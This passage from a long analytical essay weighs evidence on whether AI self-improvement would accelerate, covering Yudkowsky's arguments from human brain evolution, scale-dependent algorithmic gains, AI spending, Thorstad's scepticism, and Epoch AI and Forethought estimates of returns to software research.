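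As our ancestors' mental algorithms improved, their brains grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's by Yudkowsky's figure, though most measurements put the ratio closer to three and a half. He concludes that better algorithms made it worthwhile to spend more energy on thinking. Five million years of improvement also did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against the view that each equal step in intelligence always takes several times as much computing as the last.

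However, the argument establishes only a direction, not a value for k. The benefit of a larger brain is how much it improves thinking multiplied by how much better thinking increases the number of surviving children, and the fossil record doesn't separate the two. Yudkowsky points out that von Neumann, despite his intelligence, had only one child. The size of the human birth canal may also have limited head growth. But some people have unusually large heads without having endangered their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in very recent evolution. He thinks it plausible that recent improvements in efficiency have reduced the total resources the brain uses, as in the light-bulb case.

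A more serious confounder is that brains could have grown without any improvement in their algorithms if hunting and cooking gave our ancestors more energy, just as a household uses more light when electricity gets cheaper. Rivalry with other clever people could have had the same effect by making extra thinking more valuable. Skulls preserve the size of a brain but not its algorithms, so these explanations are hard to tell apart.

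We can't learn much about the effect of brain size on intelligence by comparing living people. Brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variation in scores, and childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could account for some of that. But some people have brains 25% larger than average, and they are not superintelligent.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about the cause, natural selection improved the brains; they did not redesign themselves. The argument supports the claim that investing in better algorithms increases the value of investing in more hardware.

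Yudkowsky thinks a larger brain also increases the benefit of a better algorithm. In a brain the size of a spider's, a better algorithm would help very little. A mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread and has half the chance of spreading at all, so one with a thousandth of the advantage would probably never spread. By the same logic, adding computing power alone might raise an AI project's k, the amount of further gain each unit of gain unlocks, from below 1 to above 1, as adding uranium bricks can make a nuclear pile go critical. Yudkowsky sees very little way to estimate how likely that is.

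### Algorithms that pay more at larger scale

AI research offers a more direct test of this link. Researchers measure an algorithmic gain by how much more computing the old method needs to train an equally good model. If it needs three times as much, the gain is threefold. A scale-independent gain is the same for small and large models, while a scale-dependent one might be twofold for a small model and a thousandfold for a very large one.

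Until recently, researchers gave scale-dependent gains little weight. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used published results for hundreds of models to estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes in how steeply performance rises with scale contributed almost nothing to that estimate. A version of the paper's statistical model in which all progress came from such changes predicted the data about as well as a version with no algorithmic progress.

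In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the best-known changes in design and training. Together, the changes they tested produced a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding rough allowances for better data and other untested changes brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

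They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM was a standard design for language models before 2017, and the transformer has largely replaced it. Their fitted curves imply that ten times as much computing cuts a transformer's avoidable error by about 19% and an LSTM's by about 14%, so the gap between them widens with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

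Extended to the scale of 2023, the curves imply that switching from LSTMs to early transformers produced a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla rule, a better way to divide computing between model size and training data, multiplied that by 3.7. Everything else in the calculation contributed a factor of about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain. At the small scale of the experiments, the total for the whole period might be only about 20-fold.

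These results also show how a one-off gain can look like a steady stream of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use the same methods but train with more computing power each year. Their algorithmic efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a plain transformer. The apparent growth comes from a single discovery that became more valuable as companies bought more chips, though someone who saw only the 63% figure might infer that researchers were making one discovery after another.

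The exact totals are very uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the older 22,000-fold estimate, calls the extrapolation to modern scale heroic. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, and another method gives an even wider range. Epoch AI also suspects that better training data explains much of the progress, and Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data.

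Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than they found. They counted mixture of experts, a technique that uses only part of a model on each piece of text, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other estimates, sevenfold and twentyfold, that both increase with scale. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale too, because a model must solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes. By contrast, filtering out poor training data may help small models and eventually harm large ones.

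If most gains depend on scale, better algorithms and more computing each raise the return on the other, much as Yudkowsky supposed for brains. More computing may also make new algorithms easier to find. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a survey and some small tests, which also found that researchers needed large amounts of computing to develop and validate the biggest past advances.

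This helps a loop in which more chips can be bought, but a software loop with fixed computing would lose the part of past progress that came from using old discoveries at larger scale. Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency would have taken about thirteen months to double, instead of about seven, if computing had stayed fixed at a fairly small level. (That calculation uses an earlier version of the experiments, which gave larger totals.) Nearly all the remaining progress would come from the transformer, so progress would be much slower without another discovery of that kind.

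Epoch AI's writer considers a software explosion less likely for this reason but does not rule it out. Automated researchers might find large gains that need no extra scale, or keep improving data. Forethought adds that the same evidence could support the opposite conclusion, since each increase in scale might make previously useless methods worthwhile. If the loop began after a large expansion of computing, many new discoveries could then be available, even if the chip supply stopped growing at that point.

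Companies may have found scale-dependent methods because they were scaling up and tested ideas with that in mind. If computing had stayed fixed, they might have looked for other improvements and found some. The experiments can show which past methods benefited from scale, but not what researchers would have discovered without it.

### Has cheaper AI brought more spending?

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1 prompted debate about whether the Jevons effect applies to AI. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which took about a tenth as much computation to train as comparable models. Many commentators expected AI companies to need fewer chips, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited Jevons and predicted the opposite.

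Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not with his reason, the Jevons effect. Economists widely dispute that effect in modern energy markets, where most studies find that efficiency reduces total use. Greater efficiency has often raised water consumption, while more economical cars have tended to save fuel. The outcome depends on how readily buyers substitute the cheaper good for others. Lower AI prices should increase the share of income that people spend on AI if it can replace many other inputs, including human labour, and reduce that share if it is only useful alongside them.

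Epoch AI expected spending to rise because better algorithms, especially scale-dependent ones, make large training runs more rewarding, and because cheaper AI services can replace more human work. The record up to early 2025 fits this prediction. The computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had been falling about threefold a year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the recent fall at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, including improvements made after the main training phase. Spending on AI computing had grown more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era. The computation used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so developers used their efficiency gains to build better models rather than to shrink their training runs.

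The pattern has since become more complicated. In 2026 Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data and practice environments for reinforcement learning. A gain in one part of AI development can therefore lead to more spending in another, which training computation alone doesn't measure.

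Ordinary computers show that a Jevons effect can also end. The price of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share then declined, even though computers kept getting cheaper, and Epoch AI put it at about 0.6% in early 2025. This may be because buyers had enough, since a second smartphone adds little to the first. Spending on AI could follow the same course once most people have a good assistant for routine tasks. It could also grow much larger if AI replaced workers across the economy, because wages make up about 60% of American output, roughly a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware.

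None of this proves that cheaper AI caused the extra spending. Investors supplied much of the capital because they expected large future profits, companies feared falling behind their rivals, and customers wanted better products. All of them might have spent more even if algorithms had not improved. Some of the causation may also run the other way, because if many algorithmic gains grow with scale, higher spending on chips would have made the algorithms look more efficient.

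The value of k also depends on where the money for further spending comes from. Cunningham and colleagues include an economic loop in their model, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing and data. Suppose an improved model earns a company an extra $1 billion, and the company adds $4 billion from investors to spend an extra $5 billion on chips. The $1 billion is a return on the improvement. The $4 billion is part of the loop only if investors contributed it because the model had improved, and only for as long as they expect to get their money back. Total spending alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers would also need figures for how much of each year's computing AI companies pay for out of revenue, and how much of that revenue comes from better models.

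## What human evolution shows about returns

AI companies' accounts cover only a few years. Human evolution offers a much longer record of improving minds, and it is the core of Yudkowsky's case for a k far above 1. His argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection pushed on the brains of hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, at a roughly steady rate.
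2. Their mental ability rose at a steady or growing pace. Successive improvements did not take ten times as long as the ones before.
3. Selection could not use the minds it had produced to design the next ones. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about two million years ago, could not edit its own genes.
4. An AI can work on its own design, so its ability should rise along a steeper curve.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise that the curve continues past the human level, where the record stops. Yudkowsky sees no reason for improvement to become abruptly harder at that point. People write computer programs with brains that evolved for making bows and outwitting one another, and most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is good evidence that there is room for improvement, but not of how hard the improvements are to find.

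### Folding in a curve

Yudkowsky calls the move from the third step to the fourth "folding in" the curve. His 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* illustrates it with bonds. Suppose a $100 bond pays $5 a year. After 50 years, an owner who keeps the payments in a drawer has $350, while one who reinvests them at the same rate has about $1,147.

For minds, let X be all the effort that has ever gone into improving a mind, whether from selection or from research, and suppose that ability, I, grows as X^q. If selection adds the same effort every year, a q of 1 makes ability rise in a straight line, and a q above 1 makes it curve upwards. Folding in means that the effort added each year now depends on the mind's own ability, say as I^m. Each unit of effort raises ability in proportion to I^(1−1/q), so

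dI/dt = constant × I^(1 + m − 1/q)

This is the growth equation with p = 1 + m − 1/q, so p is above 1 when m × q is above 1.

| How ability responded to effort | p if m = 0.5 | p if m = 1 | p if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 (slowing) | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| q = 1 (straight line) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| q = 2 (accelerating) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If the evolutionary curve is a straight line and m is 1, feeding the gains back in produces only exponential growth, as with the reinvested bonds. Growth becomes explosive only if the curve bends upwards or if doubling a mind's ability more than doubles its contribution to research. The largest gap in the argument is that the fossil record might provide some evidence about q but can't provide any about m, because none of our ancestors redesigned a brain.

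### Stall or breakthrough

Yudkowsky predicts that a self-improving mind will either stall without outside help or break through into a fast explosion, with only a narrow region of slow, steady progress in between. In the growth equation, if p is 2, the time to the explosion is inversely proportional to the mind's starting ability. If one mind takes a year, a mind a thousandth as able takes a thousand years and would appear to have stalled.

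The division is much less sharp for other values of p. If p is 1.1, the weaker mind takes only twice as long as the stronger one. If p is 1, both double their ability at the same rate. The prediction therefore holds only if p is well above 1, or if a mind below some minimum ability can't improve itself at all.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky defends the prediction differently, arguing that slow, steady progress would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback almost exactly. He compares this to flying through a keyhole. One reader objected that someone who can't predict the curve can't call any part of it unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's path is a different problem from estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit Earth.

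That reply is fair if p could plausibly lie anywhere in a wide range, but the keyhole is narrow only when the total gain is large. With p at 0.9, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet a thousandfold gain takes only 14 times as long as the first doubling. The words "without outside help" also matter, because a loop with k just below 1 and a steady supply of human research neither stalls nor explodes.

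### Did ability keep rising?

Throat shapes, preserved tools, campfires and a chart of brain sizes all look to Yudkowsky like evidence of steady or moderately accelerating cognitive progress. He cites them in reply to an imagined objector who picks three fossils, separated by 3.2 million and then 1.8 million years, and asks how anyone knows that the first interval didn't bring ten times as much cognitive improvement as the second.

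Current estimates shorten both intervals but mostly support him on brain size. *Australopithecus* appeared about 4.2 million years ago and had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres. Early African *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.9 million years ago with roughly 850, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago with roughly 1,400.

| Interval | Length in years | Growth per million years | Doublings per million years |
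|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* to early *Homo erectus* | 2.3 million | 170 cubic centimetres | 0.40 |
| Early *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* | 1.6 million | 340 cubic centimetres | 0.45 |

Brain growth sped up in cubic centimetres but was about steady in doublings. These figures are rough, and *Homo erectus* brains varied widely. If we use 950 cubic centimetres for *Homo erectus*, which is closer to the species' average over its long existence, the pace in doublings falls by about a quarter, far less than a tenfold slowdown.

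Brain volume is a poor measure of ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominid from Indonesia, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, and archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* also describes reconstructions of our last common ancestor with chimpanzees as speculative, because few African ape fossils survive from that time. Some researchers think that the ancestor did not closely resemble either chimpanzees or bonobos, so the difference between us and living chimpanzees may not show how much our own lineage changed.

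Yudkowsky has a second argument that doesn't rely on evidence from skulls. If each improvement in thinking had been much harder to evolve than the last, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up. Chimpanzees, for example, should have had time to start stringing words together while our ancestors were developing full grammar. Instead, humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species is far ahead of the rest in toxicity.

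Our large lead in intelligence over all other living species may be recent. Neanderthals and several other kinds of human were alive 100,000 years ago, and at least some of them may have been close to us in ability. However, they shared most of our evolutionary history, so they are weak evidence that a separate line of animals could have caught up. Chimpanzees may also have failed to become more intelligent because extra intelligence brought them few extra offspring. In that case, their example is not evidence of how hard greater intelligence was to evolve.

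### Did selection push steadily?

The first premise, that selection on hominid brains stayed constant, is probably false as it stands, and Yudkowsky accepts that selection almost certainly intensified. The more hominids did with their brains, the more their competition depended on who had the better one, whereas competition between scorpions may depend on armour. Steady progress could then hide diminishing returns, much as a laboratory can keep up its pace by hiring more people. If selection on brains was ten times as strong after *Homo erectus* as before, the same progress per year would mean a tenth of the progress per unit of selection.

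Yudkowsky uses two standard approximations from population genetics to estimate a limit on how far returns could have fallen. Suppose a new mutation gives its bearer a fitness of 1 + s, where the average is 1, so that an s of 0.01 means 1% more surviving offspring. The mutation has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, which biologists call fixation. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. The table uses an N of 10,000 and 25 years per generation.

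| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 1,840 | 46,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 18,400 | 460,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 184,000 | 4.6 million |

A new mutation with fitness advantage s has a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population, so its average gain in fitness is 2s². A tenfold fall in the advantage therefore cuts the average gain a hundredfold. If the benefit of each improvement to the brain had dropped steeply as brains got better, brain evolution would have almost stopped, but it didn't. Yudkowsky concludes that, given stronger selection, returns per mutation are unlikely to have fallen steeply.

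The limit is not strict, because mutations with small benefits may be much more common than those with large ones, and selection can act on many at once. But selection can't speed up a sequence in which each mutation is useful only after the previous one is common. Six million years is about 240,000 generations, enough for about 130 such steps if each has an advantage of 1% and must finish spreading before the next begins. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains rather than new organs, even though selection may have been far stronger.

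The more serious problem is that the formula measures reproductive success, while the argument is about gains in cognitive ability. Yudkowsky gives the example of runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer. A tiny improvement in thinking could then bring many extra children. Competition for status or food could have the same effect, since being even slightly cleverer than the neighbours would be an advantage. In either case, the cognitive gain from each mutation could shrink while its fitness advantage stayed the same. An AI predicting how a protein folds gains nothing from being slightly better than another AI, so this part of the evolutionary return would not carry over.

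The same rivalry complicates the third premise. Cleverer hominids made cleverness more valuable to their descendants, and Yudkowsky himself suggests that this could have created a positive feedback, even though selection did not use hominid minds to design new ones. If it did, the historical curve already includes some of that feedback. Treating the curve as the result of constant outside pressure and then adding feedback would count some of it twice.

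### Evolution was not selecting for technology

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argued that chimpanzee evolution did not mainly select for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it would be no surprise if simple changes made chimpanzees much better at all three. On this view, human technology looks like a sudden leap because evolution had not mainly selected for the abilities behind it, which became useful only late. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should make such gains gradually.

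According to Christiano, evolution did not select strongly for culture, partly because selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits. Passing on knowledge greatly benefits a group over many generations, but selection acts mostly on individuals, and a teacher may gain almost nothing from teaching.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo is less sure that evolution overlooked anything. Culture might have been of little use to animals until their other abilities were good enough. If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first error comes, on average, on the tenth copy. At 95%, it comes on the twentieth. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable quite suddenly, even if selection had been favouring culture all along.

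Ngo assigned a probability of about 50% to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been optimising for culture. He assigned only 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, because he expects researchers to spend long periods looking in the wrong direction. He called his estimates very rough.

In the comments, Rohin Shah defended Christiano with the example of a physics student who turns to abstract algebra after years of related mathematics. The student learns it quickly, so a graph of skill at algebra shows a sudden jump, but only because the student had been trying to learn physics instead. Shah and Ngo also discussed a thought experiment in which monkeys are bred for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected much smoother progress than in our own history, while Ngo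 leaned slightly the other way.

This dispute is mainly about whether AI will improve suddenly, not whether k is above 1. Ngo notes that even Christiano's gradual version is much faster than any mainstream view. But the objection does weaken the case for using the Moon landing as a measure of returns. If selection was not optimizing for technology, the amount of technology we have per unit of selection is a poor estimate of q. The objection also gives some support to the other side, because a process that does optimize for useful intelligence should reach it sooner than one that produced it by accident.

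Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the related argument that training might produce an AI that improves far faster than training can improve it, just as evolution produced human minds that gained abilities much faster than evolution could add them. That burst of human progress came from people learning and sharing knowledge with nearly unchanged brains, so it is not a case of folding in, where the gains go into building a better mind.

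### The luck of being here

We can only observe a planet on which intelligence evolved. Intelligence might be extraordinarily difficult to evolve, and the many planets where it failed to appear would have no one to observe that failure. A smooth record on Earth could therefore be due to luck.

Yudkowsky answers with a result from Hanson, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in 2012. In an example of the result, many burglars each have five hours to pick five locks in order, and each lock takes ten or even a hundred hours on average. Almost all of them fail, but the few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, including the hundred-hour one, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time.

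If evolution required several very unlikely steps, they should be spread roughly evenly over Earth's history. Five such steps in five billion years would take a little over 800 million years each on average, and the chance that a particular one took less than five million years is only about 0.5%. The evolution of the first complex cells could have been such a step, but the path from *Australopithecus* to us was probably too quick. Yudkowsky thinks, with less confidence, that even the path from mouse-like ancestors was too quick.

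So luck could hide a great difficulty early in the evolution of minds, but probably not in the part of the record his argument uses. This result depends on contested assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence. It also applies only to steps so hard that they almost never happen. A stretch of evolution that became five times as difficult, for example, would not count as such a step but could still lower q.

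### From evolution to engineering

Even an accurate curve of evolution's returns would not describe the returns to engineering. Yudkowsky expects engineering to be easier at every stage, because engineers can imagine a complete design and work backwards from a goal. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, since half a wheel is no use to an animal. Evolution has a long head start, but it is slow. By the formula above, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals.

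Although engineering is easier than evolution throughout, the two curves may have different shapes. Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years over the first part and less than two million over the second. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so anyone who had built a *Homo erectus* would already have nearly everything required to build a *Homo sapiens*.

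His reasoning is sound for engineers who build something like an animal brain, but AI has developed in a very different order. Evolution produced sight and movement long before language, whereas AI systems could write essays and pass law exams before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, a shortcut to human knowledge that evolution never had. AI never went through a stage resembling *Homo erectus*, so the short interval between *Homo erectus* and us is weak evidence of how long any stage of AI development should take.

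A reader of *Hard Takeoff* raised another difference in 2008. He expected an AI's program to be fairly small and already well optimised, with most of the mind in a vast set of learned numbers that even the AI might not understand. This describes today's neural networks well. Such a system can't simply rewrite its own thoughts as a programmer rewrites code, though it may still be able to train a better successor.

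### How able must the first system be?

Good's argument began with a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky thinks recursive self-improvement needs far less than this. Natural selection produced people who can write computer science papers without having any such ability. It relied on an immense search instead of intelligence, and one estimate puts that search at between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms.

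An AI could fall between evolution and a human researcher, making less intelligent changes than the researcher but far more of them, and searching more efficiently than evolution. Unlike evolution, it could also use each improvement in its next search. The lower end of Yudkowsky's range includes programs such as an optimising compiler or a genetic algorithm, which imitates mutation and selection. Improving these programs has not set off an intelligence explosion. The upper end is a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI with the mathematician's ability that thinks faster than he did and can follow many lines of research at once. Yudkowsky argues that if that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either.

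His median estimate in 2013 was well above an improved compiler and significantly below the fast von Neumann. He based it mostly on ignorance, reasoning that the true value was unlikely to be close to either end of such a wide range. The upper limit also assumes that an explosion is possible, but the gains could still shrink from one successor to the next.

New AI systems keep reaching new combinations of intelligence and search. Yudkowsky suggests treating each combination as a trial with an unknown chance of success and applying Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (successes + 1)/(trials + 2) as the probability that the next trial succeeds. After 20 failures, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%, and the chance of at least one success in the next 20 trials is 49%. A long run of failures can therefore leave a substantial chance of later success, although both figures assume that every possible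 success rate was equally likely before the first trial.

He also allows that the minimum could be much higher. Mice would presumably do no better than chance at redesigning mice, and AI systems might be equally useless at improving AI until they can do real computer science. In *Hard Takeoff* he expected the main breakthrough when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it. Until then, people would have to make nearly all the improvements themselves, which one commenter pointed out could give them years or decades of warning.

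## Measured returns to AI software research

Human evolution is at best indirect evidence of how hard AI is to improve, but several groups have estimated this more directly by comparing how much software has improved with how much research that took. They estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Fully automated research can accelerate only if r is greater than 1. Sceptics had reasons to expect low returns before anyone made these estimates.

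### Exponential searches and logarithmic gains

Many computing problems require a search through possibilities, and the number of possibilities tends to grow exponentially. With ten options at each move, a game program that plans ten moves ahead has 10 billion sequences to consider. Planning one more move ahead raises that to 100 billion and so takes ten times the computing.

Yudkowsky bases his argument for the fizzle scenario on this pattern. Suppose an AI puts w units of cognitive work into improving itself and gets back only log(w) units of performance. If it adds that gain to its original work and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the results are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651, after which they hardly change. The further gain from each unit of gain, k, is about 0.01. Starting with 10,000 times as much work would only triple the result.

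This conclusion depends on how performance affects the amount of work the AI can do. The formula treats each unit of performance as one more unit of effort, which makes little difference when added to the first hundred. Suppose instead that each unit of performance multiplies the AI's useful work by e, about 2.7. After the first round, the AI does 10,000 units of work instead of 100, which raises its performance to 9.21, and the next round raises it to 13.8. Each round adds 4.605 to performance, so k is exactly 1, even though the returns to work are still logarithmic. Supporting the fizzle argument therefore requires evidence that better AI adds to research effort rather than multiplying it.

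Chess is the usual example of logarithmic returns, because each doubling of a chess program's computing adds a roughly similar number of Elo points. But the Elo scale is itself logarithmic, with a 400-point lead corresponding to odds of 10 to 1. If each doubling of computing added 60 points, it would multiply the program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.4, so the odds would grow roughly as the square root of computing. Those returns would still diminish, but much less sharply than logarithmic returns.

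These figures measure how much a given program gains from more computing. A software loop depends instead on how much research it takes to get more out of the same computing. Such improvements could be easy to find even where extra computing brings little.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) bases his scepticism on the record of research. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, but later ones can take days or weeks.

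Thorstad's examples come from several industries. Adjusted for inflation, each billion dollars of drug research led to over forty American drug approvals in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The example closest to AI is semiconductor research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, only by devoting far more people and money to it, which Thorstad considers unsustainable.

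However, research can get much harder and still have an r well above 1. Forty-three years of Moore's law amount to about 21 doublings. Research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level over that time, so keeping up the pace took 18 times the research effort, or about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5 for semiconductor research. Forethought cites similar estimates by Tom Davidson, of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for the kind of chips used in AI, but warns that both may be somewhat too high.

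Returns to research were much lower in the American economy as a whole. Epoch AI reports that Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies an r of about 0.32, and that its own attempt to replicate the result gave 0.25. Ideas became harder to find both in chips and in the wider economy, but a twentyfold increase in research produced more than twenty doublings of chip capacity, while the same increase would have produced little more than one doubling of the economy's productivity.

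### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which holds that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them. He disputes the claim about growth, but grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level.

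He first shows how much growth the hypothesis requires. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years at a doubling every two years. In Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Fast growth also tends to end. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026, but its fast growth ended.

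Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis starts out so implausible that a few suggestive considerations cannot make it credible. He thinks its advocates must give many excellent reasons to believe that growth will be this fast for this long, and that the hypothesis deserves little credence until they do.

The best reply to Thorstad's fishing analogy is that Jones's research equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through its exponent β, and still allows automated research to accelerate if r is above 1. An advocate of an intelligence explosion can therefore accept everything Thorstad reports about drugs, crops and chips, but would need to show that returns to AI research are closer to those of the chip industry than to those of the whole economy.

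Thorstad's burden of proof is also lighter for smaller claims. An r somewhat above 1 for the next ten doublings would not be extraordinary for a technology that runs on chips with an r of 5. Thorstad separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. His burden of proof is reasonable for claims of sustained growth, though, because an r measured today is not direct evidence of what r will be after efficiency has risen a thousandfold.

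### How to estimate r

Estimating r requires data over time on software efficiency and research input. If both have grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if efficiency doubles every year while cumulative research input doubles every two years, r is 2.

This ratio cannot separate λ, which accounts for duplicated work, from β, which accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Estimating them separately requires data with some ups and downs. If researchers do twice as much work for a few months, how much progress speeds up indicates λ. If progress then slows while the amount of work stays the same, the slowdown indicates β. Fitting Jones's equation to the data involves trying many pairs of values and keeping those that best reproduce the actual path of progress.

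Good data of this kind are rare. The best that Epoch AI found come from Stockfish, an open-source program that is among the strongest at chess. Whenever its developers adopt an improvement, they estimate how many Elo points it gains. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. From these data, Epoch AI estimated an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

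That estimate is only a little over one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the chess data favour a loop that slows down but do not rule out one that accelerates. However, testing a chess program mostly takes computing, so this r may describe the returns to running experiments as much as the returns to having ideas.

For each of four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only one figure for progress, the average rate of improvement over several years. It measured research by the number of people publishing relevant work. Its Bayesian method started with a wide range of possible values and used the data to narrow it. With only one figure for each kind of software, Epoch AI could not check whether the equation fit, and the starting range had a large influence on the answer.

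The table combines these results with two later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Tadepalli includes in his own comparison.

| Software | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Playing | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | Solving | 1.1 | includes 1 |
| Image recognition | Training | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
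| Image recognition, later estimate | Training | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of practice needed | 1.6 | includes 1 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | Solving | 3.5 | includes 1 |
| Language models, later estimate | Training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Epoch AI gave chess more weight than its other four fields because the chess data were much better. The chess figures are also among the few that concern the computing needed to run a program, which is the kind of efficiency that determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support. But chess programs have little in common with the large neural networks that might do AI research.

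### From image recognition to a forecast

Forethought used these estimates in March 2025 to judge r for AI software in general, giving the most weight to image recognition. It also roughly estimated r at around 4 for algorithms of all kinds, because the typical algorithm had become about 28% more efficient each year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year. Forethought advised particular caution about that estimate.

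Forethought then argued that the true r could be higher than the image-recognition data suggest. Those data leave out new AI capabilities, as well as improvements made after the main training phase, which multiply the benefit of better training. Allowing for both, Forethought estimated r at between 1 and 4. It lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stopped growing, because much past progress may have depended on having more chips for experiments.

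Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published that August, made the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training phase | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
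| Researchers can no longer exploit ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between 2025 and 2030 | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row is an estimate of how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as being able to train a model with twice as much effective computing. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, so Forethought chose 2. The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. Efficiency had doubled every nine months by Epoch AI's method, but only every 16 months when OpenAI measured progress towards one fixed level of performance. The last row assumes that r falls in a straight line to zero as software approaches its physical limit, which Forethought estimates is about ten orders of magnitude away.

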